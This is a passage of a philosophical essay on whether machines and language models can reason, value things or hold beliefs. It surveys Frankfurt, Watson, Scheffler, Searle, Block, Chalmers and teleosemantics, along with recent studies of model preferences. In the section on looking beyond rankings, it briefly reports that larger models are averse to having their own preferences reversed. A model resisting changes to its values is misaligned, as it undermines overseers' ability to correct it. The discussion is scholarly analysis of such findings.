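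If desires are functional states, both accounts are functional throughout, because a desire about a desire is a state that tends to strengthen or weaken another state. This makes the accounts easy to apply to machines, perhaps too easy. A thermostat has at most one desire, for a warmer room, and no state directed at that desire. But suppose an engineer adds a controller that tracks the heating bill and stops the thermostat from switching on the boiler when it gets too high. One state now blocks another from producing action, which is what the addict is trying to do, yet hardly anyone would say the heating system values thrift. A defender of Frankfurt or Lewis can fairly reply that the controller only responds to the bill and doesn't represent the thermostat's desire as a desire. But then one control loop acting on another isn't enough for valuing.

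Critics also ask why the addict's second-order desire should represent what he values any more than his craving does, since it is just another desire, and he might have a third-order desire to be rid of it.

### Judging something good

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) holds that to value something is to judge it good, and that anyone who judges a thing good also desires it to some extent. But many other desires arise regardless of what the person judges good. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, even though he gives the injury no value at all, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh.

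Two of Watson's other characters show that people can make the same choice while valuing different things. One man believes his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. Another thinks sex is worthwhile but decides that a celibate life would be more fulfilling. If both abstain, only the second man thinks he is giving up something worthwhile.

Watson uses decision theory to separate two pictures of an agent. In both, the agent assigns an initial value to each possible outcome, combines these values with the probabilities, and takes the action with the highest result. On the picture Watson associates with Hume, reason only does this calculation. On the one he associates with Plato, reason also sets the initial values, by judging what is good. An ordinary chess program fits Hume's picture, since its search works equally well with any set of scores. To value anything in Watson's sense, the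 program would need to be able to judge that its scores were wrong, and that judgement would have to affect how it played.

Watson says that we cannot identify a person's values from the content of her desires. She may want to eat because she is hungry or because she thinks it good to be well nourished. These desires differ in their source, or in their role in her whole system of desires and ends. This is a functional distinction, and we can test for it by changing the circumstances. If she learns that the food has no nutritional value, a desire that came from her judgement about nourishment should disappear, but her hunger will not.

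It is harder to say in functional terms what makes an inner state a judgement that something is good. A language model has to represent what people call good in order to predict what they write, but it could do this without judging those things good itself, just as an anthropologist can learn a village's taboos without following them. On Watson's account, the judgement has to come with motivation, so the state would have to guide the model's choices as well as what it writes about ethics.

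*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that Watson gives no criteria for telling whether someone's values are rational, so he only moves the regress from desires to values. This is a serious problem if values are supposed to explain rational self-control, but it matters less for deciding whether a system values anything, because people can value things for bad reasons. For example, a miser values gold even if he can't defend his love of it.

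### Caring what happens to it

Samuel Scheffler's essay "Valuing", collected in *Equality and Tradition* (2010), addresses the opera case, where the judgement is present but is not enough for valuing. On his account, valuing combines several conditions. A woman who values a friendship believes that it is worthwhile. She is also emotionally vulnerable to what happens to it, so she worries when her friend is ill and feels hurt when her friend lies to her, and these emotions seem appropriate to her. Finally, she treats facts about the friendship as reasons, so if her friend is moving house on Saturday, she sees that as a reason to keep the day free.

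The belief and the responsiveness to reasons could be functional in the way that Watson's judgements could. Emotional vulnerability has a functional side too. A loss takes over someone's attention, disrupts her plans and goes on affecting her for weeks. Whether the loss must also feel like something to her is a separate question about consciousness.

A thermostat doesn't count as valuing anything on any of the four accounts. It has no state directed at its own states, it doesn't judge that warmth is good, and a cold room can't upset it. The structure of physics as a whole gives no more sign of such states, which is part of why Chalmers's cosmic mind seemed not to value anything. A neural network that chooses consistently is a harder case, because its choices don't show whether it meets the main requirement of any of the accounts.

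| Account | What is functional | What stable choices leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | All of it, if desires are | Does the network want to have the preferences it has? |
| Frankfurt | All of it, if desires are | Does it try to control which preference it acts on? |
| Watson | The influence of judgement on action; the judgement too, if beliefs are functional | Do its choices come from a judgement that something is good? |
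| Scheffler | Belief, treating facts as reasons, and the effects of emotion; the feeling is disputed | Do losses and threats affect it, and does it treat them as mattering? |

### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the most ambitious attempt to find values in language models, relies mainly on choices. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times, with some randomness in the model's output, then swapped the order of the outcomes and asked again. If a model always answers "A", each outcome is chosen half the time, which they count as indifference.

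There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they asked about a selection and fitted a formula to the answers. The formula treats the utility of each outcome as a quantity that varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with a variance σ². The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²) ),

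where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*.

As an invented example, suppose that less poverty has an average utility of 2, the kayak 1, and ten dollars 0, each with a variance of 1. The utilities of less poverty and the kayak differ by 1, and the square root of their summed variances is √2, or about 1.41. Dividing gives 0.71, and Φ(0.71) is about 0.76, so the model should choose less poverty over the kayak 76% of the time. It should choose the kayak over ten dollars equally often. Less poverty and ten dollars differ by 2, so the model should choose less poverty 92% of the time. If each variance were only 0.25, the utilities would overlap less, and a difference of 1 would be enough for 92%.

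Unlike the trivial utility function, the formula can therefore wrongly predict choices for pairs that were not used to fit it. It also can't fit a cycle, in which a model usually picks *x* over *y*, *y* over *z*, and *z* over *x*, because the number assigned to *x* would have to be greater than itself.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the formula predicted the choices of larger models better. Larger models also gave more decisive answers, and their preferences contained fewer cycles. If a model chose by tossing a coin, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. In the largest models, the figure was below 1%.

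The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Linear probes could predict the utilities from a model's activations, more accurately in larger models, but this doesn't show that the models used the utilities.

The experiment that attracted the most attention compared human lives across countries. Mazeika and colleagues estimated the utility of different numbers of lives in each country, fitted a curve for each country, and used the curves to find the numbers of lives in two countries that had equal utility. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, roughly ten lives in the United States had the same estimated utility as one in Japan.

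*Utility Engineering* concludes that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". There is good evidence that the larger models had something close to a single preference ordering over these outcomes, at least when they had to choose. But a researcher who gave the addict the same kind of test would also find a preference ordering, with the drug at the top. That ordering would correctly describe what he chooses without showing that he values the drug.

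### Answers that move with the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubt that such tests find even a stable preference. They gave five models, including GPT-4o, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of the answers of people in different countries.

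Similar shifts appeared when the models weren't asked about values directly. Instead, they rated pairs of job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Some preferences were far more fragile than others. Asking the models to explain themselves before giving a rating had an effect of 0.770 on their preference between long-term and short-term attitudes, but only 0.015 on their preference about hierarchy.

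Khan and colleagues also repeated the comparison of lives in a simpler form, with eleven countries. When GPT-4o had to favour one country at least slightly, it produced a ranking, as it had for Mazeika and colleagues. When Khan and colleagues added a "No preference" option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

*Utility Engineering* had already reported that the utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it stayed much the same across seven languages and different phrasings and labels, and when prompts included deliberate typing errors or long stretches of unrelated software code. These checks address part of the criticism, but they kept the forced choice, so they don't show how a neutral option would affect the results.

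The two sets of results can be reconciled. Mazeika and colleagues measured how well whole lists of utilities matched, for outcomes ranging from getting a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. A model could rank those two outcomes the same way in every format while its answers to closer comparisons depended on the wording. Stability over the whole list therefore gives little support to a claim about one small difference, such as that GPT-4o values lives in one country more than lives in another.

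A forced choice can also turn indifference into a consistent ranking. Imagine a woman who has to choose between pairs of charities that she considers equally good. To save time, she always picks the one whose name comes first alphabetically. Her choices contain no cycles and a utility function fits them perfectly, but she doesn't care about alphabetical order. If she could answer "No preference", she would do so every time.

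But the neutral answer isn't clearly the true one either. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny favouring one country's people when asked outright, and they trust the pattern of choices more. We often judge people the same way. If a manager says that all universities are equally good but hires only from his own, we infer his view from his hiring. One reason is that he faces the consequences of a bad hire. GPT-4o faced no consequences for its answers in either format, so there is less reason to trust one over the other.

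### Choices with a price

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) tried to make models give something up to follow their preferences. They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. First they asked each model many times what it would like to talk about. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 often named consciousness. Then they had each model control an agent in a virtual building with four rooms, each containing twenty letters to read and answer. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics. The other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model, respectively.

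Each model had ten sessions in each of three conditions. In the first, it could enter any room. In the second, it had 200 coins to spend, and after it had read four letters, entering the favourite room cost 20 coins and entering the critical room cost 2. In the third, it earned 2 coins for entering the favourite room and 20 for entering the critical one. The table gives the average number of letters that the two newer models read per session.

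| Condition | Opus 4: favourite room | Opus 4: critical room | Sonnet 4: favourite room | Sonnet 4: critical room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 4.6 | 2.0 | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Favourite room costs most | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Critical room pays most | 3.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

Opus 4 read the most letters in its favourite room in every condition, although the gap almost closed when the critical room paid more. Sonnet 4 had a stronger preference than Opus 4 when choice was free, but gave it up when another room paid more coins. Sonnet 3.7 had no clear favourite at first. Only 26% of the letters it read were on its stated topics, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. It went to the critical room most often once that room paid best.

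This is better evidence than a list of answers, because what Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 said they liked predicted where they went. The evidence from the coin costs is less convincing. Tagliabue and Dung never told the models what the coins were for, and a person who spends play money to keep visiting a favourite room hasn't given up much. A model could also pay once and stay to read several letters, so the number of letters it read doesn't measure how much it paid. Still, the coins changed the models' behaviour, so the models weren't treating them as irrelevant.

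A second experiment supports the worry about wording. Tagliabue and Dung gave the models a 42-item questionnaire about wellbeing, with each item in a separate conversation and possible totals from 42 to 294. Opus 4 averaged 178, but 204 when asked to put its reply in a block of computer code. Sonnet 3.7's average rose from 210 to 253 when it first had to judge whether an unrelated conversation was suitable for a newspaper. Within each format, repeated scores usually stayed within a few points of the average, so someone who used only one format would have found the model very consistent.

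Tagliabue and Dung accept that, on more demanding views of what a preference is, their results aren't strong evidence that the models have preferences. All the models in these studies are several generations old, so the figures may not hold for current models.

### Looking for more than a ranking

Some results in these studies come closer to what Lewis and Frankfurt require. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare various outcomes with futures in which the model's own preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their strong preferences. This aversion is a preference about preferences, so it is more relevant to Lewis's account than a choice between a kayak and ten dollars.

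Avoiding a reversal of its preference may not show that a model wants to keep that preference for its own sake. The model could avoid the reversal only because it would make the lower-ranked outcome more likely, just as a father who loves his children could refuse a pill that would make him indifferent to them only because they would then be less safe. To separate the two explanations, researchers could describe a future in which the model's preference has reversed but nothing it does can affect either outcome. If the model still ranked that future low, the result would fit Lewis's account better.

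The closest example to the unwilling addict is a single session with Opus 4. While the critical room offered the most coins, the model wrote that it needed "to resist the temptation to simply accumulate coins" and stopped in the hallway. Later it entered a room, read nothing, and returned to the hallway, where it stayed until the session ended. In another session, it went in and out of the critical room to collect coins and wrote a lofty justification for doing so. Sonnet 3.7 spent most of its time collecting coins and described this as a success.

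If the first session shows a second-order volition, the statement about temptation should have helped to keep the model in the hallway. Nobody tested whether it did. The model had also learned from much human writing about temptation, so it could produce a familiar story without any such conflict behind it. Researchers could delete the statement, or replace it with one that approved of collecting coins, and see whether the model still stayed in the hallway. If it went straight back to the coins, the statement would at least have affected its behavior.

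A person might judge all lives equally valuable and still favour some countries when she has to choose quickly. If her judgement is a value in Watson's sense, it gives her some motivation to correct those choices once she notices them. GPT-4o's conflicting answers about human lives could be used to look for similar correction. One could show it its unequal choices next to its answers of "No preference" and check whether its later forced choices become more equal, including in new wordings and about new countries. Between them, the two studies found both kinds of answer, but neither looked for this kind of correction.

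Paired choices provide the least evidence about Scheffler's conditions. Each question ends when the model outputs "A" or "B". Nothing happens to the outcome it picked, so disappointment or relief cannot affect what it does afterwards. In a better test, researchers would let a model work towards something over a long task, destroy part of what it had achieved, and check whether the loss changed what the model attended to and planned, even when nobody asked about the loss.

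Inconsistent choices don't show that a system values nothing, either. If the unwilling addict managed to abstain on some days, for no reason anyone could find, his choices would fit a utility function less well, but he would value his health just as much.

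## Whether organisation is enough without consciousness or a history

If beliefs and desires are functional states, then on several accounts of reasoning and valuing, a system could reason and value things through its organisation alone. Many philosophers deny that beliefs and desires are functional states. Some argue that the states of such a system have no meaning of their own, others that thinking requires consciousness, and others that a state gets its meaning from its history.

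### The man in the Chinese room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives badly burned, and he storms out without paying. Most people would say he didn't eat it, though this isn't in the story. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

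Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argues against the claim that such a computer literally understands the stories. He imagines doing its work by hand. He sits in a locked room, knowing no Chinese, and people outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing. They call these the script, the story and the questions, but he doesn't know that. A rule book in English tells him which shapes to hand back in response to which other shapes. With enough practice and good enough rules, he gives answers as good as a native speaker's. The argument can be set out in four steps:

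1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs the program.
3. He doesn't understand any Chinese.
4. So running the program isn't enough.

Searle intends the Chinese room argument to cover every program. Block meant his conversation machine to show only that one way of producing sensible answers involves no thought, and he allowed that other ways might involve it. Searle thinks a person could follow the rules of any program without learning what the symbols mean. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* also covers his later "derivation from axioms", in which he argues that programs are purely formal, minds have contents, and form isn't enough for content, so programs aren't enough for minds. Most critics dispute the claim that form isn't enough for content, which Searle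 supports mainly with the Chinese room.

According to the systems reply, the man is only part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers by having the man memorise everything and do the work in his head. The man now contains the entire system and still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that nothing in him does.

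That conclusion doesn't follow. A whole can lack an ability that one of its parts has, as a train can't solve a crossword even if its passenger can. Similarly, the man might not understand Chinese even though he is running a system that does. Searle replies that the Chinese "subsystem" knows only that one squiggle follows another, while the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. But this describes what the man knows about the Chinese symbols, and Searle's critics are asking about the system the man runs.

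Searle is more convincing when he asks what reason there is, beyond the good answers, to believe in this second understander. If inputs, outputs and a program in between are enough, he says, the stomach understands things too, since one can describe it as processing information. Chalmers's account of implementation deals with the stomach example, because to run the Chinese program a stomach would need separate parts that would change as the program requires for every possible input. A functionalist can also agree with Searle that Schank's programs understood nothing, because their organisation was so simple, and still disagree with him about a program whose organisation matched that of a whole brain.

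The robot reply is that a program would understand if it controlled a robot that saw through a camera and moved around. Searle points out that this gives up the claim that manipulating symbols is enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot, manipulating the symbols. He wouldn't know that some of them came from the camera and others moved the robot's legs. He thinks the robot would have no beliefs.

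The first point is a problem for anyone who thinks that a program is enough by itself, but less so for functionalists, who already include causal relations to inputs and outputs in a mental state's role. The man's ignorance doesn't show much either, because no single neuron in Searle's head knows what a hamburger is, though Searle does. If hamburgers cause a symbol to appear, and that symbol makes the robot reach for hamburgers, the symbol has a connection to hamburgers that the marks in the room didn't have. It is still an open question whether that connection gives the symbol a meaning.

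Searle says that we are thinking machines ourselves, and that Martians made of different stuff might think too. In his view, a system needs the causal powers by which a brain produces understanding, and copying the brain's pattern of activity wouldn't copy these powers. In another of his examples, a man opens and closes water valves that correspond to the synapses in a Chinese speaker's brain, and neither he nor the pipes understand Chinese. But Searle doesn't say which of the brain's causal powers the pipes lack, apart from the power to produce understanding.

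### Borrowed meaning

Philosophers call the "aboutness" of thoughts and words intentionality. The word "hamburger" on a menu is about hamburgers only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. A hungry person's thought about a hamburger seems to be about hamburgers without anyone interpreting it, so its intentionality is original. Searle holds that whatever intentionality a computer appears to have is in the minds of its programmers and users.

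Dennett denies that there is a sharp line here. In a 1987 essay, he describes a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. A quarter puts it into a certain state, and if a worthless metal disc puts it into the same state, the machine has made a mistake. Someone then moves the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa is the same size and weight, and uses it to collect those coins. Although nothing inside the machine has changed, the state now means that a quarter-balboa has arrived, and an American quarter would produce it by mistake.

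Searle could agree about the drinks machine, but Dennett thinks the same is true of people. He imagines someone who wants to live until the twenty-fifth century and has herself frozen inside a robot. The robot must find energy and avoid danger for hundreds of years, so it has to form plans that she never considered. By Searle's standard, its purposes are still only derived from hers. Dennett replies that natural selection built us in much the same way, as machines for preserving genes. He concludes that if the robot's intentionality is derived because it was built for a purpose, ours is derived too.

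The robot can borrow its owner's purposes, but natural selection has no purposes. Dennett accepts this and concludes that intentionality can come from a process that has none. That makes intermediate cases between a drinks machine and a person plausible, but it doesn't show that a person's thoughts are as easy to reinterpret as the state of a coin detector. Someone thinking about lunch seems to know what she is thinking about, whatever natural selection built her to do. Searle and others believe that she can know this because she is conscious.

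### A nation that works as a brain

Block (1978), in *The China Brain*, asks whether a system could have the organisation of a mind and experience nothing. He describes a body like yours with a hollow head full of little men. A card on the wall shows a letter for the system's current state, and lights show what the senses are receiving. One man's only job is to press button O191 and change the card to M when the card shows G and light I17 comes on. The others have similar jobs, and together they carry out a machine table that describes you. Block then replaces the little men with the billion people of China, who communicate by radio, read the letter from satellites and control the artificial body for an hour.

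Block doubts that this system has any mental states, especially "qualia", the felt qualities of experiences such as pain. He accepts that a lump of grey matter seems no more likely to feel pain than a crowd does. But we know that we have brains and feel pain, so we have a reason to set aside that doubt about brains but not about the nation. The body's screams are also poor evidence of pain, because its builders designed it to imitate us.

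*A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) discusses a reply by Paul and Patricia Churchland, who argued that adequately representing the mind's complexity would require at least 10<sup>30,000,000</sup> little men, far too many for our intuitions about a billion people to be relevant. A human eye has roughly a hundred million light receptors. If each were simply on or off, they could form about 10<sup>30,000,000</sup> patterns, and a machine table that treated each pattern as a separate input would need at least that many entries.

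This number is so large because Block's system represents each total state with a single letter. If each person instead did the job of one neuron, the system would need about a hundred billion people, roughly twelve times the world's population, and would match the brain's organisation far more closely. So the Churchlands' reply doesn't remove the problem for functionalists, though it may mean that Block's original nation is the wrong example.

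Block's doubt is strongest about feelings. Someone could agree that the nation feels no pain and still think that it believes it is raining. Ruling this out requires a further argument that belief depends on consciousness.

### Thoughts that could be conscious

In the early 1990s, Searle argued for what he called the Connection Principle, that an unconscious state can be a thought only if it could in principle become conscious. A person who has never heard of chemistry can want water without wanting H<sub>2</sub>O. Her desire represents the liquid in one way and not another, and Searle calls this its "aspectual shape". He based the principle on the claim that no description of her neurons or behaviour could settle which shape her desire has, and that only consciousness could.

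Searle's connection principle allows that someone asleep believes Paris is in France, because she could think it consciously. But it implies that many of the unconscious rules psychologists use to explain vision and language aren't mental. Block, in *Consciousness and accessibility*, doubts that many cognitive scientists care whether these rules count as mental. Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, object that Searle's only argument is that he can't think of anything besides access to consciousness that would separate original intentionality from the fake kind.

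In the water example, the woman would reach for a bottle labelled "water" and ignore one labelled "H<sub>2</sub>O". If someone told her that the two were the same, she would start to treat the bottles alike. These are differences in how her desire interacts with her other states, which suggests that her functional organisation can distinguish wanting water from wanting H<sub>2</sub>O. Searle would say that such differences are only evidence of how she thinks of the liquid, but that claim needs its own argument.

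Horgan and Tienson (2002) argue in more detail for the importance of consciousness, claiming that a pervasive kind of intentionality depends on experience alone. When two people hear the same sentence and only one knows the language, they hear the same sounds but have very different experiences, because only one understands the sentence. A single listener can also notice such a difference. "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" sounds like a meaningless list until one realises that "dog" can be a verb. "Visiting relatives can be boring" may be about relatives who visit or about going to visit them, and switching between these meanings changes what it is like to hear the sentence.

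Horgan and Tienson then ask the reader to imagine a "phenomenal duplicate", a being, perhaps a brain in a vat, whose experiences have always been exactly like the reader's. If the reader seems to see a picture hanging crooked, so does the duplicate. Each experience is accurate only if there is a crooked picture in front of whoever is having it, even though the brain in a vat has never encountered a picture. They conclude that experience determines what would make these states accurate, and that the same holds for conscious beliefs, hopes and wonderings.

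In people, though, a difference in understanding comes with a difference in organisation. The listener who knows the language can answer questions about the sentence, draw conclusions from it and act on it. The examples don't show whether the meaning depends on the feeling, on these abilities, or on both. Bailey and Richards (2013) also object that Horgan and Tienson haven't shown that intentional states vary with experience in the way their argument requires. Bailey and Richards find this claim especially doubtful for thoughts that go beyond perception.

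Organisation still matters on this view. Horgan and Tienson say that a particular experience determines a particular belief only in a creature with a rich enough network of actual and possible states. So Chalmers's cosmic mind, which has experience without the structure of a reasoner, might have no beliefs even on their account.

### Zombies and the two concepts of mind

A philosophical zombie is a physical duplicate of a conscious person that has no experiences. It says "It's raining" and picks up an umbrella, and its brain goes through the same processes as the person's. Does it believe that it is raining?

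In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers distinguishes two concepts of mental states that may be confused in this question. The phenomenal concept defines a mental state by how it feels, and the psychological concept defines it by its role in causing or explaining behaviour. Learning is clearly psychological, since a system learns if it adapts its abilities suitably to what happens to it. Sensation, in its central sense, is phenomenal. Chalmers thinks both concepts refer to something real, and that philosophers are wrong to try to reduce either one to the other.

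Belief fits the psychological concept fairly well. The zombie has a state with the causes and effects of a belief that it is raining. Chalmers notes that Freud could talk about unconscious beliefs and desires without contradicting himself, which suggests that Freud was already using the words for causal roles. But Chalmers says only that "perhaps" belief can be analysed this way. He also says that many conscious thoughts feel like something and that desire often seems to exert a "tug". The zombie would lack these feelings.

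A philosophical zombie, which functions as we do but has no conscious experience, fits much, and possibly all, of what we mean by "believes". Someone who says its beliefs aren't real because it lacks experience has to explain what experience contributes to believing. Searle and the defenders of phenomenal intentionality answer that experience gives a belief its subject, such as rain. If they are right, the zombie can have a state that does everything a belief about rain does but isn't about anything.

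### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Although Chalmers thinks zombies are logically possible, he doesn't expect any to exist. Chalmers (1995) argues in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* that in our world any system with the same fine-grained organisation as a conscious being has the same kind of experiences as that being. This would be a law of nature, like the law of gravity, and wouldn't follow from the meaning of "experience".

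Chalmers begins by supposing that organisation is not enough for consciousness. He imagines a robot whose silicon chips are organised exactly like his neurons but which feels nothing. We could then turn Chalmers into the robot by replacing his neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. His experience would either vanish suddenly or fade gradually. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron could switch a whole field of experience on or off, and no law of nature we know works like that.

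If experience faded as chips gradually replaced a person's neurons, there would be someone halfway through the process, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe talks about the bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences only a tepid pink. He complains about the noise but hears only a distant rumble. His thinking is as orderly as Chalmers's own, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Some people with brain damage insist that they can see when they are blind, but their reasoning is impaired, unlike Joe's. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that Joe's experience never faded, and so that the robot left at the end of the process is conscious too.

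Searle imagined a different outcome, in which the patient realises he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could correspond to this horror, because everything in it works as it did before.

In a second argument, someone installs a neural circuit and a silicon copy of it in Chalmers's head and switches between them. If the two produced different experiences, his experience of an apple would change from red to blue and back as he looked at it, but he would notice nothing because his organisation would stay the same.

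The same reasoning applies to Block's nation if each person replaces one neuron. Chalmers extends it to the Chinese room by imagining that the people gradually take over one another's jobs, keeping written records, until one man does everything. He concludes that if the causal organisation survives among the marks on paper, the system has experiences, which the man who moves the marks needn't share.

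There are two reasons for caution. First, Chalmers assumes that judgements depend on functioning when he says Joe is mistaken. The argument is least convincing to those who think belief depends on consciousness, because they can say that Joe's belief about bright red fades along with his experience, and that only his words stay the same. Second, we already distrust the robot's claim to be conscious, and Joe's claims come from the same organisation, so an opponent may ask why we should trust his.

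Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that the conclusion leaves open whether anything except neurons and similar cells can have the required organisation. It also does not apply to systems organised differently from any conscious being, so a chess program could be unconscious even if every silicon copy of a brain is conscious.

### What a state is for

Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske hold that what a state means depends on its history. Their theories are versions of teleosemantics, on which a state's meaning depends on its function, or what it is supposed to do. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, since hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, not because they made a noise.

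Millikan applies this to representations. A certain state in a frog's brain makes it snap its tongue. Such states helped the frog's ancestors survive when there was food in front of them, so on her account the state means that food is there. If the frog snaps at a black pellet, its state is false. This answers Fodor's question about whether frogs aim at flies or at small black dots, because dots that weren't food didn't help frogs survive. It also explains how a state can misrepresent things, which is hard to explain if a state means whatever causes it.

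Dretske thinks that beliefs require learning during the individual's own life. For example, a bird might eat a monarch butterfly, get sick, and afterwards avoid butterflies with the same wing pattern. An internal state that registers the pattern now makes the bird turn away, and it came to do so because it registered the pattern. What the state indicates therefore helps explain the bird's behaviour. An inborn reflex wouldn't count as a belief, because selection among the bird's ancestors had already set up the connection.

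The best-known problem for both theories comes from a story Davidson told in 1987. Lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy articles. Davidson denied that it would have any thoughts. It can't recognise his friends, because it has never met them, and it didn't learn the word "house" in a way that would give the word meaning. For Millikan, even Swampman's heart doesn't have the function of pumping blood.

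Many people find it very hard to believe that Swampman has no thoughts. He could help a friend move house within an hour of the lightning strike, and we would predict his behaviour by asking what he believes and wants. For Dennett, being predictable in this way is nearly all it takes to have beliefs and desires. Horgan and Tienson's view implies that Swampman has thoughts if he has experiences like Davidson's. They allow that history matters for reference. A duplicate who has never had any connection with Bill Clinton can have a thought that seems to be about a man of that name, but the thought isn't about anyone.

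Defenders of teleosemantics can reply that they are describing what beliefs actually are, and that nobody will ever meet a Swampman. Chemists didn't have to consider imaginary liquids that look like water to discover that water is H<sub>2</sub>O. But the comparison assumes that real beliefs are about things because of their history. Perhaps they are about things because of how creatures are organised, and history only explains how creatures came to be organised that way. If so, Swampman has beliefs by luck, just as a key formed by chance in a volcano could open a door.

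### Whether training is a history

Unlike Swampman, a trained neural network has a history. Its states play their roles because those roles helped reduce error during training. Training is more like the bird's learning than natural selection, since it usually changes one network repeatedly instead of choosing among many that reproduce. Othello-GPT seems to come close to meeting Dretske's condition. Its predictions depend on its internal board, and training presumably gave the board that role because this improved the predictions.

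On Dretske's account, what matters is why an inner state acquired its job, so the fact that trainers chose the task doesn't show that the network's functions come from their purposes. A teacher who rewards a child for correct sums also chooses the task, but the child still ends up with her own beliefs about numbers.

It is harder to say which function training gives a system. Someone who defines function by history could say that the CoinRun network's function is to reach the coin, and that it malfunctioned when it ran past. Someone who looks at its behaviour in altered levels will say that it had a different goal all along. Both can be right if a system's function can differ from the goal it pursues. For example, a person who uses contraception isn't confused about her goals, even though natural selection shaped her desires partly because they led to children.

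The Swampman thought experiment also works with a neural network. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of Othello-GPT. The two networks would make the same predictions, and researchers could read and alter the same board in both. On a strict historical view, only the trained network represents the board. Testing the networks could not reveal this difference, though knowing that a network had been trained would be a good reason to look for such a board.

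### Thinking and caring without experience

These views give different answers about a system that has the right organisation but has never been conscious and never could be.

| View | Could it reason? | Could it value anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Searle's Connection Principle | No, because it has no thoughts | No |
| Phenomenal intentionality | No on the strongest version, and probably not on Horgan and Tienson's | The same |
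| Chalmers's psychological concept | Yes, if belief is wholly psychological | Yes, as far as valuing consists in causal roles |
| Dennett's intentional stance | Yes | It could want things; whether it values them depends on what more valuing requires |
| Millikan and Dretske | Yes, with the right history | Yes, if valuing needs only states with the right functions |

Kriegel (2013) describes the strongest version of phenomenal intentionality theory, that all intentionality is phenomenal, as a limiting case. Horgan and Tienson claim less, but they think that reference to things in the world depends on phenomenal intentionality, which would leave a system without consciousness little to reason about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that those who reject Searle's link between meaning and consciousness can hold that a program produces understanding without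 producing consciousness.

Anyone who attributes beliefs to the system can also say that it reasons in Broome's sense. If desires and judgements are functional, it could value things in Lewis's sense or Watson's. But Scheffler also requires emotional vulnerability, and people usually think of emotions as felt. A zombie whose oldest friend has died might be unable to concentrate, cancel its plans and keep picking up the phone to call her. It would do everything that grief makes people do, but without feeling any pain. The zombie can be said to have cared about her if caring about a friend is a matter of what her death does to one's life, but not if it requires feeling that pain.

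## Whether language models have beliefs and desires

Someone planning a trip with a chatbot might say that it thinks the museum is closed on Mondays and wants her to see the castle first. If belief requires consciousness, she can't know whether she is right without knowing whether the chatbot is conscious. If beliefs and desires are functional states, researchers can look for evidence of them by inspecting the activations of the language model behind the chatbot and observing what it does.

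Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have inner states that represent the world, and whether they have stable dispositions to act on those states. They find strong evidence of representation but think the question about action is still open.

### Five conditions on representation

Philosophers disagree about what makes an inner state a representation. Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from competing theories and argue that language models meet all of them, so their case doesn't depend on which theory is right.

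- The state carries information about something. On Dretske's strict version, the state must make that thing certain, given suitable background conditions. Other versions only require it to raise the probability. In 2024, Gurnee and Tegmark reported that linear probes could read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama-2, a model trained only on text.
- The state affects what the system does. After "I ate these", a model should find "apples" more probable than "apple". If researchers edit the state that seems to mark "these" as plural, and "apple" becomes more probable, the model was using that state. Such edits have worked for grammatical number, for some facts and for Othello-GPT's board.
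- The states interact as they would in ordinary reasoning. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues trained a network on the kind of addition we do with clocks, where four hours after ten is two. At first it memorised its training examples and got new sums wrong. With much more training it learned a general method, which places the numbers around a circle, and then it got new sums right.
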